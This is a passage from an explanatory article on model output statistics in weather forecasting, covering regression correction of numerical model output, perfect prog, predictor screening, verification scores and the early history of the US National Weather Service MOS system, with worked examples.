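# Model output statistics and its extensions: updatable MOS, model output calibration and generalised linear MOS

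## Why computer weather forecasts are corrected with regression

Model output statistics (MOS) is a method that turns the output of a computer weather model into forecasts for particular places. Its users pair the model's past forecasts with the weather that followed, fit a regression equation to the pairs and apply that equation to each new model forecast. Weather services have used MOS since about 1970 to forecast temperature, wind, cloud, the chance of rain and other variables. Meteorologists now classify MOS as "postprocessing", a term that came into wide use only around 2000, according to Bob Glahn, one of the method's two originators (*Operational NWP Postprocessing*, 2020). Earlier names for postprocessing were "statistical forecasting" and, for a time, "model interpretation".

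### What the model gets wrong at a station

A numerical weather prediction (NWP) model represents the atmosphere by the pressure, temperature, wind and humidity at each point of a three-dimensional grid. Starting from an estimate of the present state, it solves the equations of the atmosphere forward in time, in steps of a few minutes, out to several days. This produces a set of maps for each lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). The simplest forecast for a station is the value on the map at the station's position, which is called the direct model output.

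Direct model output is often a poor forecast for a particular station. *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts* (Kalnay, 2003) gives the reasons: models have biases, their lower boundary does not match the real terrain well, and they may represent local influences badly. Much of this is due to the spacing of the model's grid points. In the mid-1960s the main American model had points 381 km apart at 60° north, Glahn recalls, or about 340 km over the United States. The lecture *Ensemble Forecasts Initial Perturbation* (Lang, 2024) shows forecasts at 9 km, which is much finer but still too coarse for a narrow valley. If a station stands at 400 m on a valley floor and the model's smoothed ground there lies at 1,000 m, the direct model output will tend to be nearly 4 °C too cold, however good the large-scale forecast is, because air cools on average by about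 6.5 °C per kilometre of height.

Another problem is that the model has to represent processes smaller than a grid box with simplified formulas (parametrisations). In the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), for example, a parametrised shower is instantaneous and does not travel, so showers that form over the sea generally do not move inland as real ones do. ECMWF warns that the model can therefore under-predict the rain by several millimetres. The models Kalnay describes also lacked some quantities that people want, such as visibility or the probability of a thunderstorm.

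The cold valley and the stationary showers are systematic errors. They recur whenever the same conditions do, so a long enough record of forecasts and observations reveals them, and a formula can then remove them. Random error averages zero, and its sign and size change from day to day with no pattern that the available predictors could capture, so no formula can predict it.

Much of the random error comes from the starting state, which nobody can measure perfectly. Forecasters estimate this error with an ensemble, which ECMWF's *Fact sheet* describes as a set of simulations, each with slightly different initial conditions and a slightly perturbed model. ECMWF runs its medium-range model 51 times, as one control forecast and 50 perturbed members. In principle, the closer together the members stay, the more certain the forecast is. But the members have the same model structure, as ECMWF's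 *Medium Range Ensemble* explains, so a valley missing from one member's terrain is missing from all 51. Averaging the members reduces random error but not the systematic error they share. Ensembles therefore need correcting too, and the methods for doing so are now a field of their own, which *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) reviews.

### The regression equation

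The quantity to be forecast, say the temperature at a station, is the predictand $y$. The quantities that go into the formula are the predictors $x_1, \dots, x_J$. (Both words go back to a 1949 paper by Irving Gringorten of the US Air Force's Cambridge laboratory.) Linear regression forecasts the predictand as a weighted sum:

$$\hat y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_Jx_J$$

The coefficients come from a development sample of $N$ past cases for which both the predictors and the outcome are on record. Least squares picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors, $\sum_n (y_n-\hat y_n)^2$, as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to each coefficient to zero gives $J+1$ linear equations, the "normal equations". Stack the predictors in a matrix $X$ with one row per case and a first column of ones (for the constant $b_0$), and stack the observations in a vector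 $y$. The normal equations then read $X'Xb = X'y$, where the prime denotes the transpose, and their solution is

$$b = (X'X)^{-1}X'y$$

A constructed example shows what this does. On five days a model forecast 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 °C, and the station observed 9, 10, 13, 13 and 15 °C. With the model's temperature forecast $f$ as the only predictor,

$$X'X = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 70\\ 70 & 1020\end{pmatrix},\qquad X'y = \begin{pmatrix} 60\\ 870\end{pmatrix},\qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5\\ 0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

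so the equation is $\hat y = 1.5 + 0.75f$. A new raw forecast of 20 °C becomes 16.5 °C.

The obvious alternative is to subtract the average error. The model was too warm by 2 °C on average, and subtracting that from 20 gives 18 °C. The two corrections differ because the model's error was not constant: it was 1 or 2 °C on the three cooler days and 3 °C on the two warmer ones. Removing the mean error treats every day alike, whereas the slope of 0.75 lets the correction grow with the forecast temperature. (One should not trust this particular 16.5 very far. Five cases are few, and 20 lies outside the range of forecasts in the sample.)

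Small samples are a greater problem when an equation has more predictors. With enough coefficients, an equation will fit chance patterns in its development sample and then do badly on new cases, so Kalnay recommends that the number of cases, $N$, be much larger than the number of predictors, $J$. MOS equations typically have 10 to 20 predictors, which developers select from a longer list by screening regression, a stepwise procedure. To estimate how well an equation will do in practice, Kalnay recommends cross-validation, in which developers set aside, say, a tenth of the data, fit the equation to the rest, test it on the part set aside, and repeat with other tenths.

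Kalnay compares 24-hour temperature forecasts for eight American stations in July and August 1997. The direct model output had a typical error (root-mean-square, defined below) of 5.36 °C. A regression using only the model's own temperature reduced this to 2.67 °C, but it was tested on the same data used to fit its coefficients. A version that started from scratch and updated its coefficients after each day's observation, which is a fairer test of a single predictor, had an error of 3.07 °C. The MOS equations, with more than ten predictors and several years of development data, had an error of 2.29 °C. The test is small, but in it a single predictor gave most of the improvement that MOS achieved over the direct model output.

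### Classical method, perfect prog and MOS

Nothing in the least-squares formula dictates where the predictors come from, and forecasters have tried three sources.

The oldest approach, the classical method, uses no NWP model. Its developers relate observations at one time to the weather that followed. In 1905, Besson used 21 winters of data to tabulate how often precipitation fell in Paris given the pressure, or the pressure and wind direction together. The method has no model error to correct, but its only information about the coming weather is what present observations imply. Glahn judges that after the first hour or two it cannot compete well with methods that follow the movement of the air.

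In 1948 William Klein of the US Weather Bureau related five-day precipitation in the Tennessee Valley to maps of the air flow about 3 km up for the same five days, intending to feed forecast maps into the finished equations later. This is the perfect prog method ("prog" for prognosis). Its developers fit equations to observed or analysed weather, then apply them to model output as if that output were perfect (Glossary of Meteorology, *Perfect prognostic*). The method can correct for what the map leaves out, such as a station's exposure or its usual response to a westerly wind, but not for errors in the map. In Klein's own test, recounted in *50 Years of Model Interpretation at the Meteorological Development Laboratory* (Glahn, 2022), the equations put rainfall in the right class about two-thirds of the time with observed maps, but about a quarter of the time with maps that forecasters had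 drawn in advance.

MOS closes that gap by fitting its equations to the model's own forecasts. To build an equation for tomorrow's maximum temperature, developers pair each of the model's archived one-day forecasts with the maximum the station then recorded, and regress the recorded maximums on the forecasts. If the model is always too cold in the valley, the archive contains that error and the coefficients offset it. The Glossary of Meteorology's *Model output statistics* entry notes that the method also works for variables the model does not forecast explicitly. Visibility, for example, needs only a statistical relation to something in the output.

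A MOS equation needs a long archive of forecasts from a single model, preferably unchanged, but models are upgraded often. ECMWF upgrades its model roughly every year. Perfect prog equations do not depend on any one model and can draw on decades of observations. By the mid-1960s Glahn thought it obvious that equations should be based on actual forecasts, but he could not build them because models were changing too fast to leave a usable sample. Canadian forecasters used perfect prog in the 1980s to predict marine winds 36 hours ahead, so Kalnay's statement that it has seen little use except for very short forecasts may be too strong for countries other than the United States.

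The definition of MOS does not require linear regression. Neilley and Hanson write in *Are Model Output Statistics Still Needed?* that linear regression is the most common choice, but that developers have also used logistic regression and generalised additive models, which replace straight lines with smooth curves. "Generalised MOS" has no settled meaning. Here it means MOS built on generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression and suits predictands such as rain or no rain. Elsewhere, the abbreviation GMOS usually means gridded MOS, the American practice of spreading station forecasts over a map.

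### Why corrected forecasts drift towards the average

MOS developers fit a separate equation for each lead time, and this has a consequence that surprises people who expect a correction to shift forecasts and no more. With one predictor, the least-squares equation can be rewritten as

$$\hat y = \bar y + r\,\frac{s_y}{s_f}\,(f-\bar f)$$

Here $\bar y$ and $\bar f$ are the averages of the observations and forecasts in the development sample, $s_y$ and $s_f$ are their standard deviations, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The slope is the product of the ratio $s_y/s_f$, which corrects a model whose swings are too wide or too narrow, and the correlation $r$, which damps the forecast according to how much random error it contains. In the five-day example the ratio is 0.775 and the correlation is 0.968, so nearly all of the reduction in slope from 1 to 0.75 comes from the model's overly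 wide swings.

At longer lead times, the correlation between forecasts and observations becomes the main influence on the regression slope. *Survey of Common Verification Methods in Meteorology* (Stanski, Wilson and Burrows, 1989), in the chapter *Common Verification Methods*, compares Canadian wind forecasts with 575 observations from a buoy. The correlation falls from 0.789 for the analysis at hour 0 to 0.595 at 36 hours, and the regression line becomes visibly flatter. If forecasts and observations had equal spread, a forecast of 10 knots above average would be corrected to 7.9 knots above average at hour 0 and to about 6 at 36 hours. When the correlation is zero, the slope is also zero and the equation gives the sample mean every day.

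This is the right thing to do if the aim is a small squared error. If a model has bias $B$, its forecasts vary as much as the weather does, with standard deviation $s$, and their correlation with the observations is $r$, then the raw mean squared error is $B^2 + 2s^2(1-r)$ and the error after regression is $s^2(1-r^2)$. As $r$ falls to zero, the raw error tends to twice the natural variance plus the squared bias, and the corrected error tends to the natural variance alone, which are the limits Kalnay gives. Once the correlation drops below 0.5, even an unbiased raw forecast is worse than forecasting the average, whereas the regressed forecast is never worse than the average, at least on the development data.

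MOS cannot predict random error, but it can give less weight to forecasts that tend to contain a lot of it. Perfect prog cannot do this, because its developers fitted its coefficients to observed weather rather than forecasts, so the coefficients are the same at every lead time. Anyone who inspects errors by eye can also mistake random error for systematic error. A model with purely random errors will seem to exaggerate its warmest and coldest forecasts, because those fall disproportionately on days when the random error pushed the forecast away from the average. This is one way that seemingly systematic errors can have a non-systematic origin, a possibility ECMWF warns its users about.

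### How forecasters measure the result

For forecasts of a single number, write $f_n$ for the forecast and $y_n$ for the observation in each of $N$ cases. The bias is the mean error, $\frac1N\sum(f_n-y_n)$; a positive value means that the forecasts are too high on average. The mean absolute error (MAE) is $\frac1N\sum|f_n-y_n|$. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of $\frac1N\sum(f_n-y_n)^2$ and gives large errors more weight. The reduction of variance compares the mean squared error with that of a forecaster who always quotes the average:

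$$RV = 1-\frac{\sum(f_n-y_n)^2}{\sum(M-y_n)^2}$$

$M$ is either the long-term climate mean or the sample mean. Stanski and colleagues prefer the climate mean because nobody knows the sample mean until the period is over. A perfect forecast has a reduction of variance of 1, and a value below zero means $M$ would have been the better forecast.

Applied to the five days of the example, with $M$ as their mean of 12 °C, the measures come out as follows.

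| | Bias (°C) | MAE (°C) | RMSE (°C) | Reduction of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw forecast | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.19 | 0 |
| Mean error removed | 0 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Regression | 0 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

The raw forecasts rose and fell with the weather almost perfectly, but they scored no better than a forecast of 12 °C every day. The bias in the last row is zero because least squares with a constant term always produces zero bias on its own development sample. Zero bias alone is also little evidence of accuracy, since large errors of opposite sign cancel.

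Probability forecasts need other measures, such as the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A 30% chance of rain scores 0.09 on a dry day and 0.49 on a wet one. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of the World Meteorological Organization, warns that the score can make forecasts of rare events look better than they are. A forecaster who always gives a 1% chance to something that happens one day in a hundred gets an excellent score with no skill. The Brier skill score therefore compares the forecast with a reference such as climatology. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's Brier score to the reference's.

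Reliability is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain should turn out wet. Sharpness is the tendency to issue probabilities near 0 or 100%, or more generally to forecast something other than the average. It depends only on the forecasts, so a sharp forecast can be quite wrong. The damping in a MOS equation reduces sharpness at long lead times. Forecasters can restore the lost variability by "inflating" the corrected values, but Stanski and colleagues point out that this reduces reliability.

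The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges a whole probability distribution for a quantity such as temperature. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be $x$ or lower, and $y$ is the temperature observed, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}$ is 1 if the observation is at or below $x$ and 0 otherwise. The integrand is the squared error of the Brier score for the event "no warmer than $x$", so the CRPS adds up that error over every possible threshold. It has the units of the forecast variable, lower is better, and for a forecast that names a single value it equals the absolute error.

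If the temperature turns out to be 18 °C, the corrected forecast of 16.5 °C scores 1.5 as a single number. A normal distribution centred on 16.5 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C scores 0.99, because it gives some probability to warmer outcomes. A distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 3 °C also scores 0.99. If the temperature had been exactly 16.5 °C, the narrower distribution would have scored 0.23 and the wider one 0.70.

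## The original model output statistics of 1969 to 1972

Glahn got the stable archive of forecasts that MOS needs by building his own model. In 1964 the US Weather Bureau formed the Techniques Development Laboratory (TDL), and Charles Roberts, who headed a project on aviation forecasting, asked Glahn for a short-range model with finer detail than the national one. Glahn recalls this as a difficult task for someone without modelling experience. Dale Lowry joined him in 1965, and they planned from the start to run the model, save its output and later relate the weather to it. Glahn and Lowry (1967), in *Short range, subsynoptic surface weather prediction*, described the goal as forecasts on a scale of about 50 miles, from 1 to about 18 hours ahead.

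### Two models and the latest observations

They called the result the Subsynoptic Advection Model (SAM). "Subsynoptic" means smaller than the highs and lows on an ordinary weather map, and advection is the transport of heat, moisture and other properties by the wind. SAM's grid points were about 95 km apart, a quarter of the national model's spacing, in a 35 by 35 square over the eastern United States. To save time, Glahn and Lowry combined two existing models, one for pressure near the ground and one for moisture, both of which follow the air as it moves. To forecast the pressure at a point, SAM traces the air back upwind, takes the value where the air started, and adjusts it for changes along the path, such as changes in terrain height.

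The thickness of a layer of air is the vertical distance between two pressure levels. It measures the layer's average temperature, since warm air takes up more room. SAM's moisture variable, the saturation deficit, is the amount by which the thickness between 1,000 and 500 millibars (roughly the lowest 5.5 km) would have to shrink through cooling before precipitation fell, given the moisture in the air. It is zero where precipitation is already falling. No instrument measures it, so Lowry and Glahn estimated it from the dew point, cloud and weather that ground stations reported, using regression equations fitted to two years of data from 56 stations. The equations explained about 86% of the variance in the logarithm of the column's water vapour. Regression therefore supplied part of SAM's starting state as well as correcting its output.

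The other model was the Weather Bureau's main one, the six-layer primitive equation (PE) model, which had run since June 1966. It forecast 36 hours ahead, and later 48. According to Dallavalle's *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, its output came only every 12 hours and its lowest layer was about 500 m deep, so a statistical method could add detail. SAM also relied on the PE model for the flow higher up. Glahn found spurious waves in the PE model's hourly heights, so strong that the change in one hour could exceed the real change in 36. He fitted a cubic curve to the hourly values at each grid point and used the curve in SAM instead.

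SAM's main advantage was its timing. The PE model started from balloon soundings at 0000 and 1200 UTC, while SAM started from surface reports at 0700 and 1900 UTC, about two hours before local forecasters issued their public forecasts. A MOS equation could therefore combine the PE model's forecast of the larger weather pattern, SAM's more detailed and more recent forecast, and the station's latest observation. However, SAM's forecasts extended only 17 hours past its last observation, so they covered no more than the first period of the public forecast.

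The acronym MOS first appeared in a memorandum of October 1969. Glahn and Lowry (1972) defined the method in a paper published in December 1972, when the National Weather Service (formerly the Weather Bureau) was already sending out three kinds of MOS forecast by teletype and facsimile. Their definition, which NOAA's *What is MOS?* still quotes, allows predictors that the model forecasts "at some projection time(s)". The plural means developers can use forecasts for hours other than the one they are predicting.

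### Choosing predictors by forward screening

The two models offered many more predictors than a short sample could support. Glahn and Lowry chose among them by screening regression, which Robert Miller of the Travelers Research Center had brought to meteorologists' attention in 1958. The procedure ranks predictors by their reduction of variance in the development sample.

The program first fits a one-predictor equation for every candidate and keeps the candidate with the greatest reduction of variance. It then tries each remaining candidate alongside the one it has kept, and adds whichever improves the equation most. It keeps adding predictors this way until the equation has as many terms as the developer allows, or until no remaining candidate would increase the reduction of variance by at least some minimum, say 1%.

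Suppose the predictand is a station's maximum temperature, and the candidates are the model's forecasts of temperature 1.5 km up, of thickness and of the southerly wind. Let their correlations with the maximum be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. The first two carry much the same information and have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, while the wind has a correlation of only 0.1 with either. For a single predictor the reduction of variance is the squared correlation, so the temperature enters first, with 0.64. For a pair it is

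$$R^2=\frac{r_1^2+r_2^2-2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the predictors' correlations with the predictand and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other. Adding the thickness would raise the figure to 0.65, and adding the wind raises it to 0.74. The wind therefore enters second, although on its own it is the weakest of the three. The thickness would now add only 0.008, and with a 1% minimum the program stops at two predictors.

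Forward screening never removes a predictor once it is chosen, so six predictors picked one at a time may not be the best six. Computers of the day could not test every possible set. In an earlier study of rain in the Mississippi Delta, Glahn tried picking predictors in pairs and found no improvement over picking them singly, but he had only 184 cases, so the test was weak.

The choice of stopping rule is partly subjective. Miller used a modified F-test. The ordinary F-test tests whether a predictor chosen in advance reduces the variance by more than chance would, but screening picks the best of many candidates, which will look significant even if all of them are worthless. Miller's version allowed for the number of candidates. Glahn objects that it still ignored the correlation between successive days' weather and the non-normality of many of the variables, so the exact significance level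 can't be known. He instead required a minimum percentage reduction in variance, and TDL's later programs kept this rule.

### Yes-or-no predictors and probabilities

Every predictor in the first precipitation equations was binary, equal to 1 if the model's forecast exceeded a cut-off and 0 otherwise. Several such predictors with different cut-offs let a linear equation approximate a curve. For example, if rain becomes common only when the forecast humidity exceeds 70%, the equation can jump at 70% and stay flat elsewhere.

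A developer who divides the forecast humidity into five classes can give each class its own digit, or let each digit stand for passing a threshold:

| Forecast humidity | One digit per class | One digit per threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest class | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Second | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Third | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Fourth | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| Highest class | 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

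Both codes hold the same information. With a digit per class, the developer has to leave one digit out of the regression, because the five always add up to 1 and so duplicate the constant, which leaves $X'X$ without an inverse. Glahn preferred thresholds and thinks they contributed to TDL's success. With thresholds, neighbouring classes differ in one digit and distant classes in several, whereas with a digit per class any two classes differ in exactly two digits. The choice matters most when screening stops early, because a single threshold splits the whole sample into a drier and a wetter part, while a single class digit only separates one class from all the others.

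The predictand can also be binary. Least squares estimates the average of the predictand under given conditions. If the predictand is 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones, that average is the frequency of rain. Miller named this "regression estimation of event probabilities" (REEP) in 1964, although Iver Lund of the Air Force's Cambridge laboratory had published the idea in 1955. With one binary predictor, the equation reproduces the observed frequencies. Suppose the humidity forecast was below the threshold on 120 days, 12 of them wet, and above it on 80 days, 48 of them wet. The fitted equation is $\hat p = 0.10 + 0.50x$, where $x$ is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, which gives the observed 10% and 60%. With several predictors, the equation adds their contributions, and the total can fall below 0 or above 1.

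Some predictands have more than two classes. For ceiling height (the height of the lowest cloud layer covering most of the sky), Joseph Bocchieri and Glahn used five classes that covered every case without overlapping, and fitted one equation to each. All five equations had the same predictors, which guarantees that the five probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write $y_k$ for the column of zeros and ones that records whether each case fell in class $k$. The coefficients for that class are $b_k=(X'X)^{-1}X'y_k$. Since every case falls in exactly one class, the five columns add up to a column of ones, $\mathbf 1$, which is also the first column of $X$. Therefore

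$$\sum_k b_k=(X'X)^{-1}X'\mathbf 1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\ \vdots\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The five constants add up to 1 and the five coefficients of each predictor add up to 0, so the sum is 1 whatever the model forecasts. This argument requires every equation to use the same predictors, because otherwise $X$ would differ between equations. Screening therefore needs a small change. At each step, the program selects the candidate that adds most to the reduction of variance of any one class and includes it in all the equations.

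### Precipitation: one equation for eighty stations

On 12 February 1969 the Weather Bureau began issuing MOS probabilities of precipitation, defined as at least 0.01 inch (0.25 mm) at a point, for the eastern United States. For the morning run, separate equations covered the six hours from 1200 UTC, the next six hours, and the whole twelve. Glahn and Lowry fitted them independently, so nothing ensured that the twelve-hour probability would be at least as high as the probability for either half.

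They wanted an equation for each station, but the sample was too small, so they pooled the data from 80 stations and fitted a single "generalised-operator" equation for each period. Every station still got its own forecast, because the values of the predictors differed from place to place. Pooling multiplies the number of cases, but it assumes that a given saturation deficit means the same chance of rain on the coast as in the mountains. Stations under the same storm are also not independent, so the effective sample grows by less than the number of cases.

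The equation for the first six hours used SAM's saturation deficit and pressure, the PE model's precipitation and mean relative humidity, and the precipitation observed at the station in the previous 12 hours. The climatological frequency of precipitation was also a candidate predictor, but screening did not select it. Glahn took this to mean that moisture information for the specific time mattered more than a broad average.

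Glahn and Lowry also used separate equations for a summer half of the year, April to September, and a winter half, October to March. The same humidity forecast can mean a scattered thunderstorm in July and a day of steady rain in January, and a single equation would average the two. TDL kept this division in later work and renamed the halves the warm and cool seasons.

SAM covered only the east. On 1 January 1972 TDL extended the probabilities to all 48 contiguous states by replacing SAM with a model that traced the paths of air through the PE model's winds. The developers now pooled stations by region, grouping those where precipitation had occurred about equally often when the PE model forecast a mean relative humidity of 75% or more. Although each equation was based on only one season of data, the MOS probabilities beat those of the forecasters at the National Meteorological Center, the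 central office that ran the models, in a one-year test. The test used the Brier skill score, with 15 years of monthly frequencies at each station as the reference. The MOS probabilities were about as good as those of local forecasters, except in the first period, when the local forecasters did better, probably because they had seen several more hours of observations. The central office stopped drawing its own precipitation chart and sent out the MOS chart instead.

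### Wind: separate equations for direction and speed

The first MOS wind forecasts were issued before the method was called MOS. Around 10 June 1968 the Weather Bureau began sending out surface wind forecasts for 105 eastern stations, which TDL computed from SAM's geostrophic wind (the wind that the pressure pattern would produce without friction). The equations contained only a constant and the two components of the geostrophic wind. TDL had only a few months of data, so it pooled all the stations, fitted the equations to observations at 1200 UTC and applied them at every lead time. In October it dropped the constant because the constant could produce an unrealistic wind direction when the geostrophic wind was very light.

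Wind direction does not suit linear regression. Winds from 350° and 10° differ by only 20°, but their numerical average is 180°, the opposite direction. Glahn therefore fitted one equation to the eastward component $u$ and another to the northward component $v$, and calculated the direction from the two forecasts.

The same two forecasts also yield a speed, $\sqrt{\hat u^2+\hat v^2}$, but Glahn showed in 1970 that it is too low on average. Regression forecasts the average wind vector under given conditions, and the length of an average vector is never greater than the average of the lengths. If in some situation the wind blows at 10 knots from the west half the time and at 10 knots from the south the other half, the average vector has two components of 5 knots and a length of 7.1, though the speed was 10 knots every time. In general, if the component forecasts are unbiased and their errors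 have variances $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$, then

$$E(u^2+v^2)=\hat u^2+\hat v^2+\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2$$

The shortfall therefore grows as the components become harder to forecast, usually as lead time increases. To remedy this, TDL added a third equation with the observed speed as its predictand.

Once the archive had grown, each station could have its own equations. Glahn and Lowry considered about 200 cases per station enough. The station's latest observed wind was an important predictor, and they forced certain geostrophic terms into the equations regardless of the screening results, to keep the forecast consistent with SAM. For a test at ten stations, they fitted equations to the summers of 1967 and 1968, made a forecast for every day of April and May 1969, and compared the results with Weather Bureau staff's airport forecasts. The MOS winds were as good or better. The test was fair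 because the 1969 data had not been used to fit the equations, but it covered only two spring months at ten stations. The first single-station MOS wind equations went into service around July 1970.

A similar comparison for April and May 1972, with equations that used the PE model instead of SAM, was less one-sided. MOS forecast speed better than the airport forecasters at all three hours tested and direction better at 1800 and 2400 UTC, but the airport forecasters were better on direction at 1200 UTC. The comparison of errors left out many light winds because airport forecasts did not mention winds expected to be below 10 knots.

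### Maximum temperature: a draw with perfect prog

For temperature, MOS competed with Klein's perfect prog equations, which had supplied forecasts for 131 cities since September 1968 and in April 1970 replaced the temperature chart that the central forecasters had been preparing. Annett, Glahn and Lowry (1972), in *The use of model output statistics (MOS) to estimate daily maximum temperatures*, related each day's maximum to the forecasts of SAM and the PE model, again by screening. They fitted an equation for each station and season, and refitted it every six months before testing it on the coming season. About ten predictors worked best.

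The first equations had biases that varied from month to month. An equation for April to September has one constant, which cannot be right for both ends of the season if the relation between model and station changes over those months. Most of the bias went away when the developers offered two more predictors, $\cos(2\pi d/365)$ and $\sin(2\pi d/365)$, where $d$ is the day of the year. Any weighted sum of these is a wave with a period of one year, and the weights set its height and the date of its peak. Least squares can therefore fit an annual cycle of any size and timing, and the equation stays linear in its coefficients.

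Tests at a small number of stations ran from April 1969 to September 1971. According to Dallavalle, MOS was about as accurate as Klein's perfect prog forecasts and less accurate than the official human forecasts. This was a modest result for a method whose main supposed advantage over perfect prog was that it corrects the model's errors. The small sample probably explains part of this, since the MOS equations were based on only a few seasons of forecasts. Klein's screening could also pick predictors from grid points almost anywhere in the country, whereas the MOS equations used only the model's values at the station. Glahn and Lowry also suspected that changes to the PE model during the sampling period caused some of the remaining bias.

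Perfect prog also had the practical advantage that its equations could be applied to a new model without refitting. In March 1970 the Weather Bureau switched the input of Klein's equations from older models to the PE model, and the forecasts improved even though the equations were unchanged. Klein nevertheless came to favour MOS. In *Forecasting local weather by means of model output statistics* (1974), he and Glahn called it one of the most successful ways of complementing a model's raw output with statistics.

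### Rain or snow

The last of the early products was the probability that precipitation, if it fell, would be frozen. The development sample for such a conditional probability contains only the hours when precipitation was falling. Multiplying the conditional probability by the probability of precipitation gives the overall chance of frozen precipitation. If the chance of precipitation is 60% and the conditional chance of frozen precipitation is 30%, the chance of snow or sleet is 18%.

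In 1957 A. J. Wagner published a relation between thickness and the frequency of frozen precipitation. Before running the regression, Glahn and Lowry used this relation to convert the models' forecast thickness into a probability, which they included as a candidate predictor. Screening chose it first, and the PE model's temperatures then added only a little. Because Wagner's relation is a curve, this predictor gave the linear equation its main non-linear effect. The equations pooled all stations. They showed a bias on new data, and Glahn and Lowry again suspected that a change to the PE model was the cause.

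Pooling stations is doubtful here because the thickness that separates rain from snow varies from station to station. For a national version announced in 1972, Bocchieri and Glahn first fitted an S-shaped logit curve to two winters of PE forecasts at each of 182 stations, to estimate the thickness at which frozen and liquid precipitation were equally likely. They did the same for two forecast temperatures. They then expressed every forecast as a departure from its own station's 50% value, pooled the stations and fitted the final curves. A given departure means much the same at every station, so the equations had both a large sample and some local detail.

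### What the equations assume

The equation has to be linear only in its coefficients, so it can still include curved relationships, as it does through thresholds, annual waves and Wagner's relation. But the developer has to choose each curve beforehand. The equation also adds the effects of its predictors together, so it misses a case where humidity matters only when the air is rising, unless someone supplies that combination as a predictor. *Empirical Temperature Forecasting*, a later study with data from Huntsville, Alabama, attributes the Weather Service's continued use of linear models for maximum temperature mainly to the time and effort that non-linear ones would have taken.

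Ordinary least squares also assumes that the errors are equally variable in every case, which cannot be true for a yes-or-no predictand. If the probability of rain is $p$, the variance of the outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and less than 0.05 when $p$ is 5%. This unequal variance does not bias the coefficients, but they are less precise than those from a fit that gave more weight to the less variable cases, and the usual significance tests no longer apply. For temperature, the more practical problem is that the equation gives a single number, with no indication that the forecast is less certain when a front might or might not arrive than on a settled day.

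The assumption that the model stays the same failed within the first year. On 29 October 1969 the National Meteorological Center changed the way the PE model handled moisture, and the model's humidity and precipitation over the eastern United States became too low. The MOS equations had been fitted to the old version, so their probabilities of precipitation were also too low. On 5 December TDL put in new equations that used SAM alone. These had a lower reduction of variance and a narrower range of forecasts, which shows how much the PE model had contributed. PE predictors returned in September 1970, after further changes to the model. When TDL fitted new summer equations for 1971, it used data from 1967 to 1969 and left out 1970. For the summer of 1972 it used data from 1971 alone. The developers feared that many small changes to the PE model had added up, so they left out most of the available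 data to keep the sample uniform.

Even if the model does not change, the development sample must resemble the days on which forecasters will use the equation. TDL repeatedly relaxed this requirement. It applied one set of precipitation equations to both the morning and evening runs, and in April 1969 it kept the winter equations for frozen precipitation in service, warning forecasters that they might be less reliable than before. Longer archives reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. NOAA notes that MOS does not account for unusual climatic conditions or for model errors that occur only in particular weather situations.

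## The United States national system and the problem of changing models

The trials of 1969 to 1971 had found MOS about as accurate as Klein's perfect prog method for forecasting maximum temperature. Later experiments, in which Klein took part, favoured MOS, and in August 1973 the National Weather Service adopted it for its national temperature forecasts. The new equations covered 228 stations. The Weather Service had introduced national MOS wind forecasts that May, and it added cloud, ceiling height and visibility in 1974. It called these forecasts "guidance". Local forecasters received them by teletype and could use, change or ignore them.

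The system had about 3,000 equations in the early 1970s. *Model Output Statistics (MOS)* (Antolik, 2012), a lecture from the laboratory that developed the equations, reports that by 2012 there were 9 million, maintained by about twelve meteorologists, and 75 million forecasts a day. Dallavalle, who worked on the system for 32 years, quotes a 2015 count of 3.7 million "unique" equations, so the totals depend on how one counts. The number grows quickly because each combination of station, season, model run and lead time can need its own equation. The short-range system covered about 1,990 sites and 27 lead times, from four model runs a day in two seasons, which comes to about 430,000 equations for temperature alone if each combination has its own.

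### How developers built and ran the equations

Developers first had to define the predictand. Until 1985 the MOS minimum temperature was the lowest of the calendar day, whereas local forecasters were predicting the lowest of the night. From October to March, nearly a quarter of calendar-day minimums occurred close to midnight at the end of the day rather than around sunrise. The laboratory therefore switched to daytime maximums and night-time minimums. Stations did not report these directly, so where the calendar-day value fell outside the relevant hours, the laboratory estimated the daytime or night-time value from three-hourly readings.

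Developers next had to choose whether to pool stations. Antolik shows why they usually fitted temperature equations station by station. At Columbus, Ohio, in January 1994, a single predictor, the forecast thickness of the lowest 1.5 km or so of the atmosphere, gave a reduction of variance of 93% for the day's maximum temperature. At Quillayute, on the coast of Washington State, the same predictor gave 27%. Heavy rain and low cloud are too rare at any one station to fit separate equations, so developers continued to pool stations by region for these.

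Antolik's rain equation for Columbus has two predictors, the forecast mean relative humidity $h$ in per cent and a binary $x$ that is 1 when $h$ is at least 70:

$$\hat p = -0.234 + 0.007h + 0.478x$$

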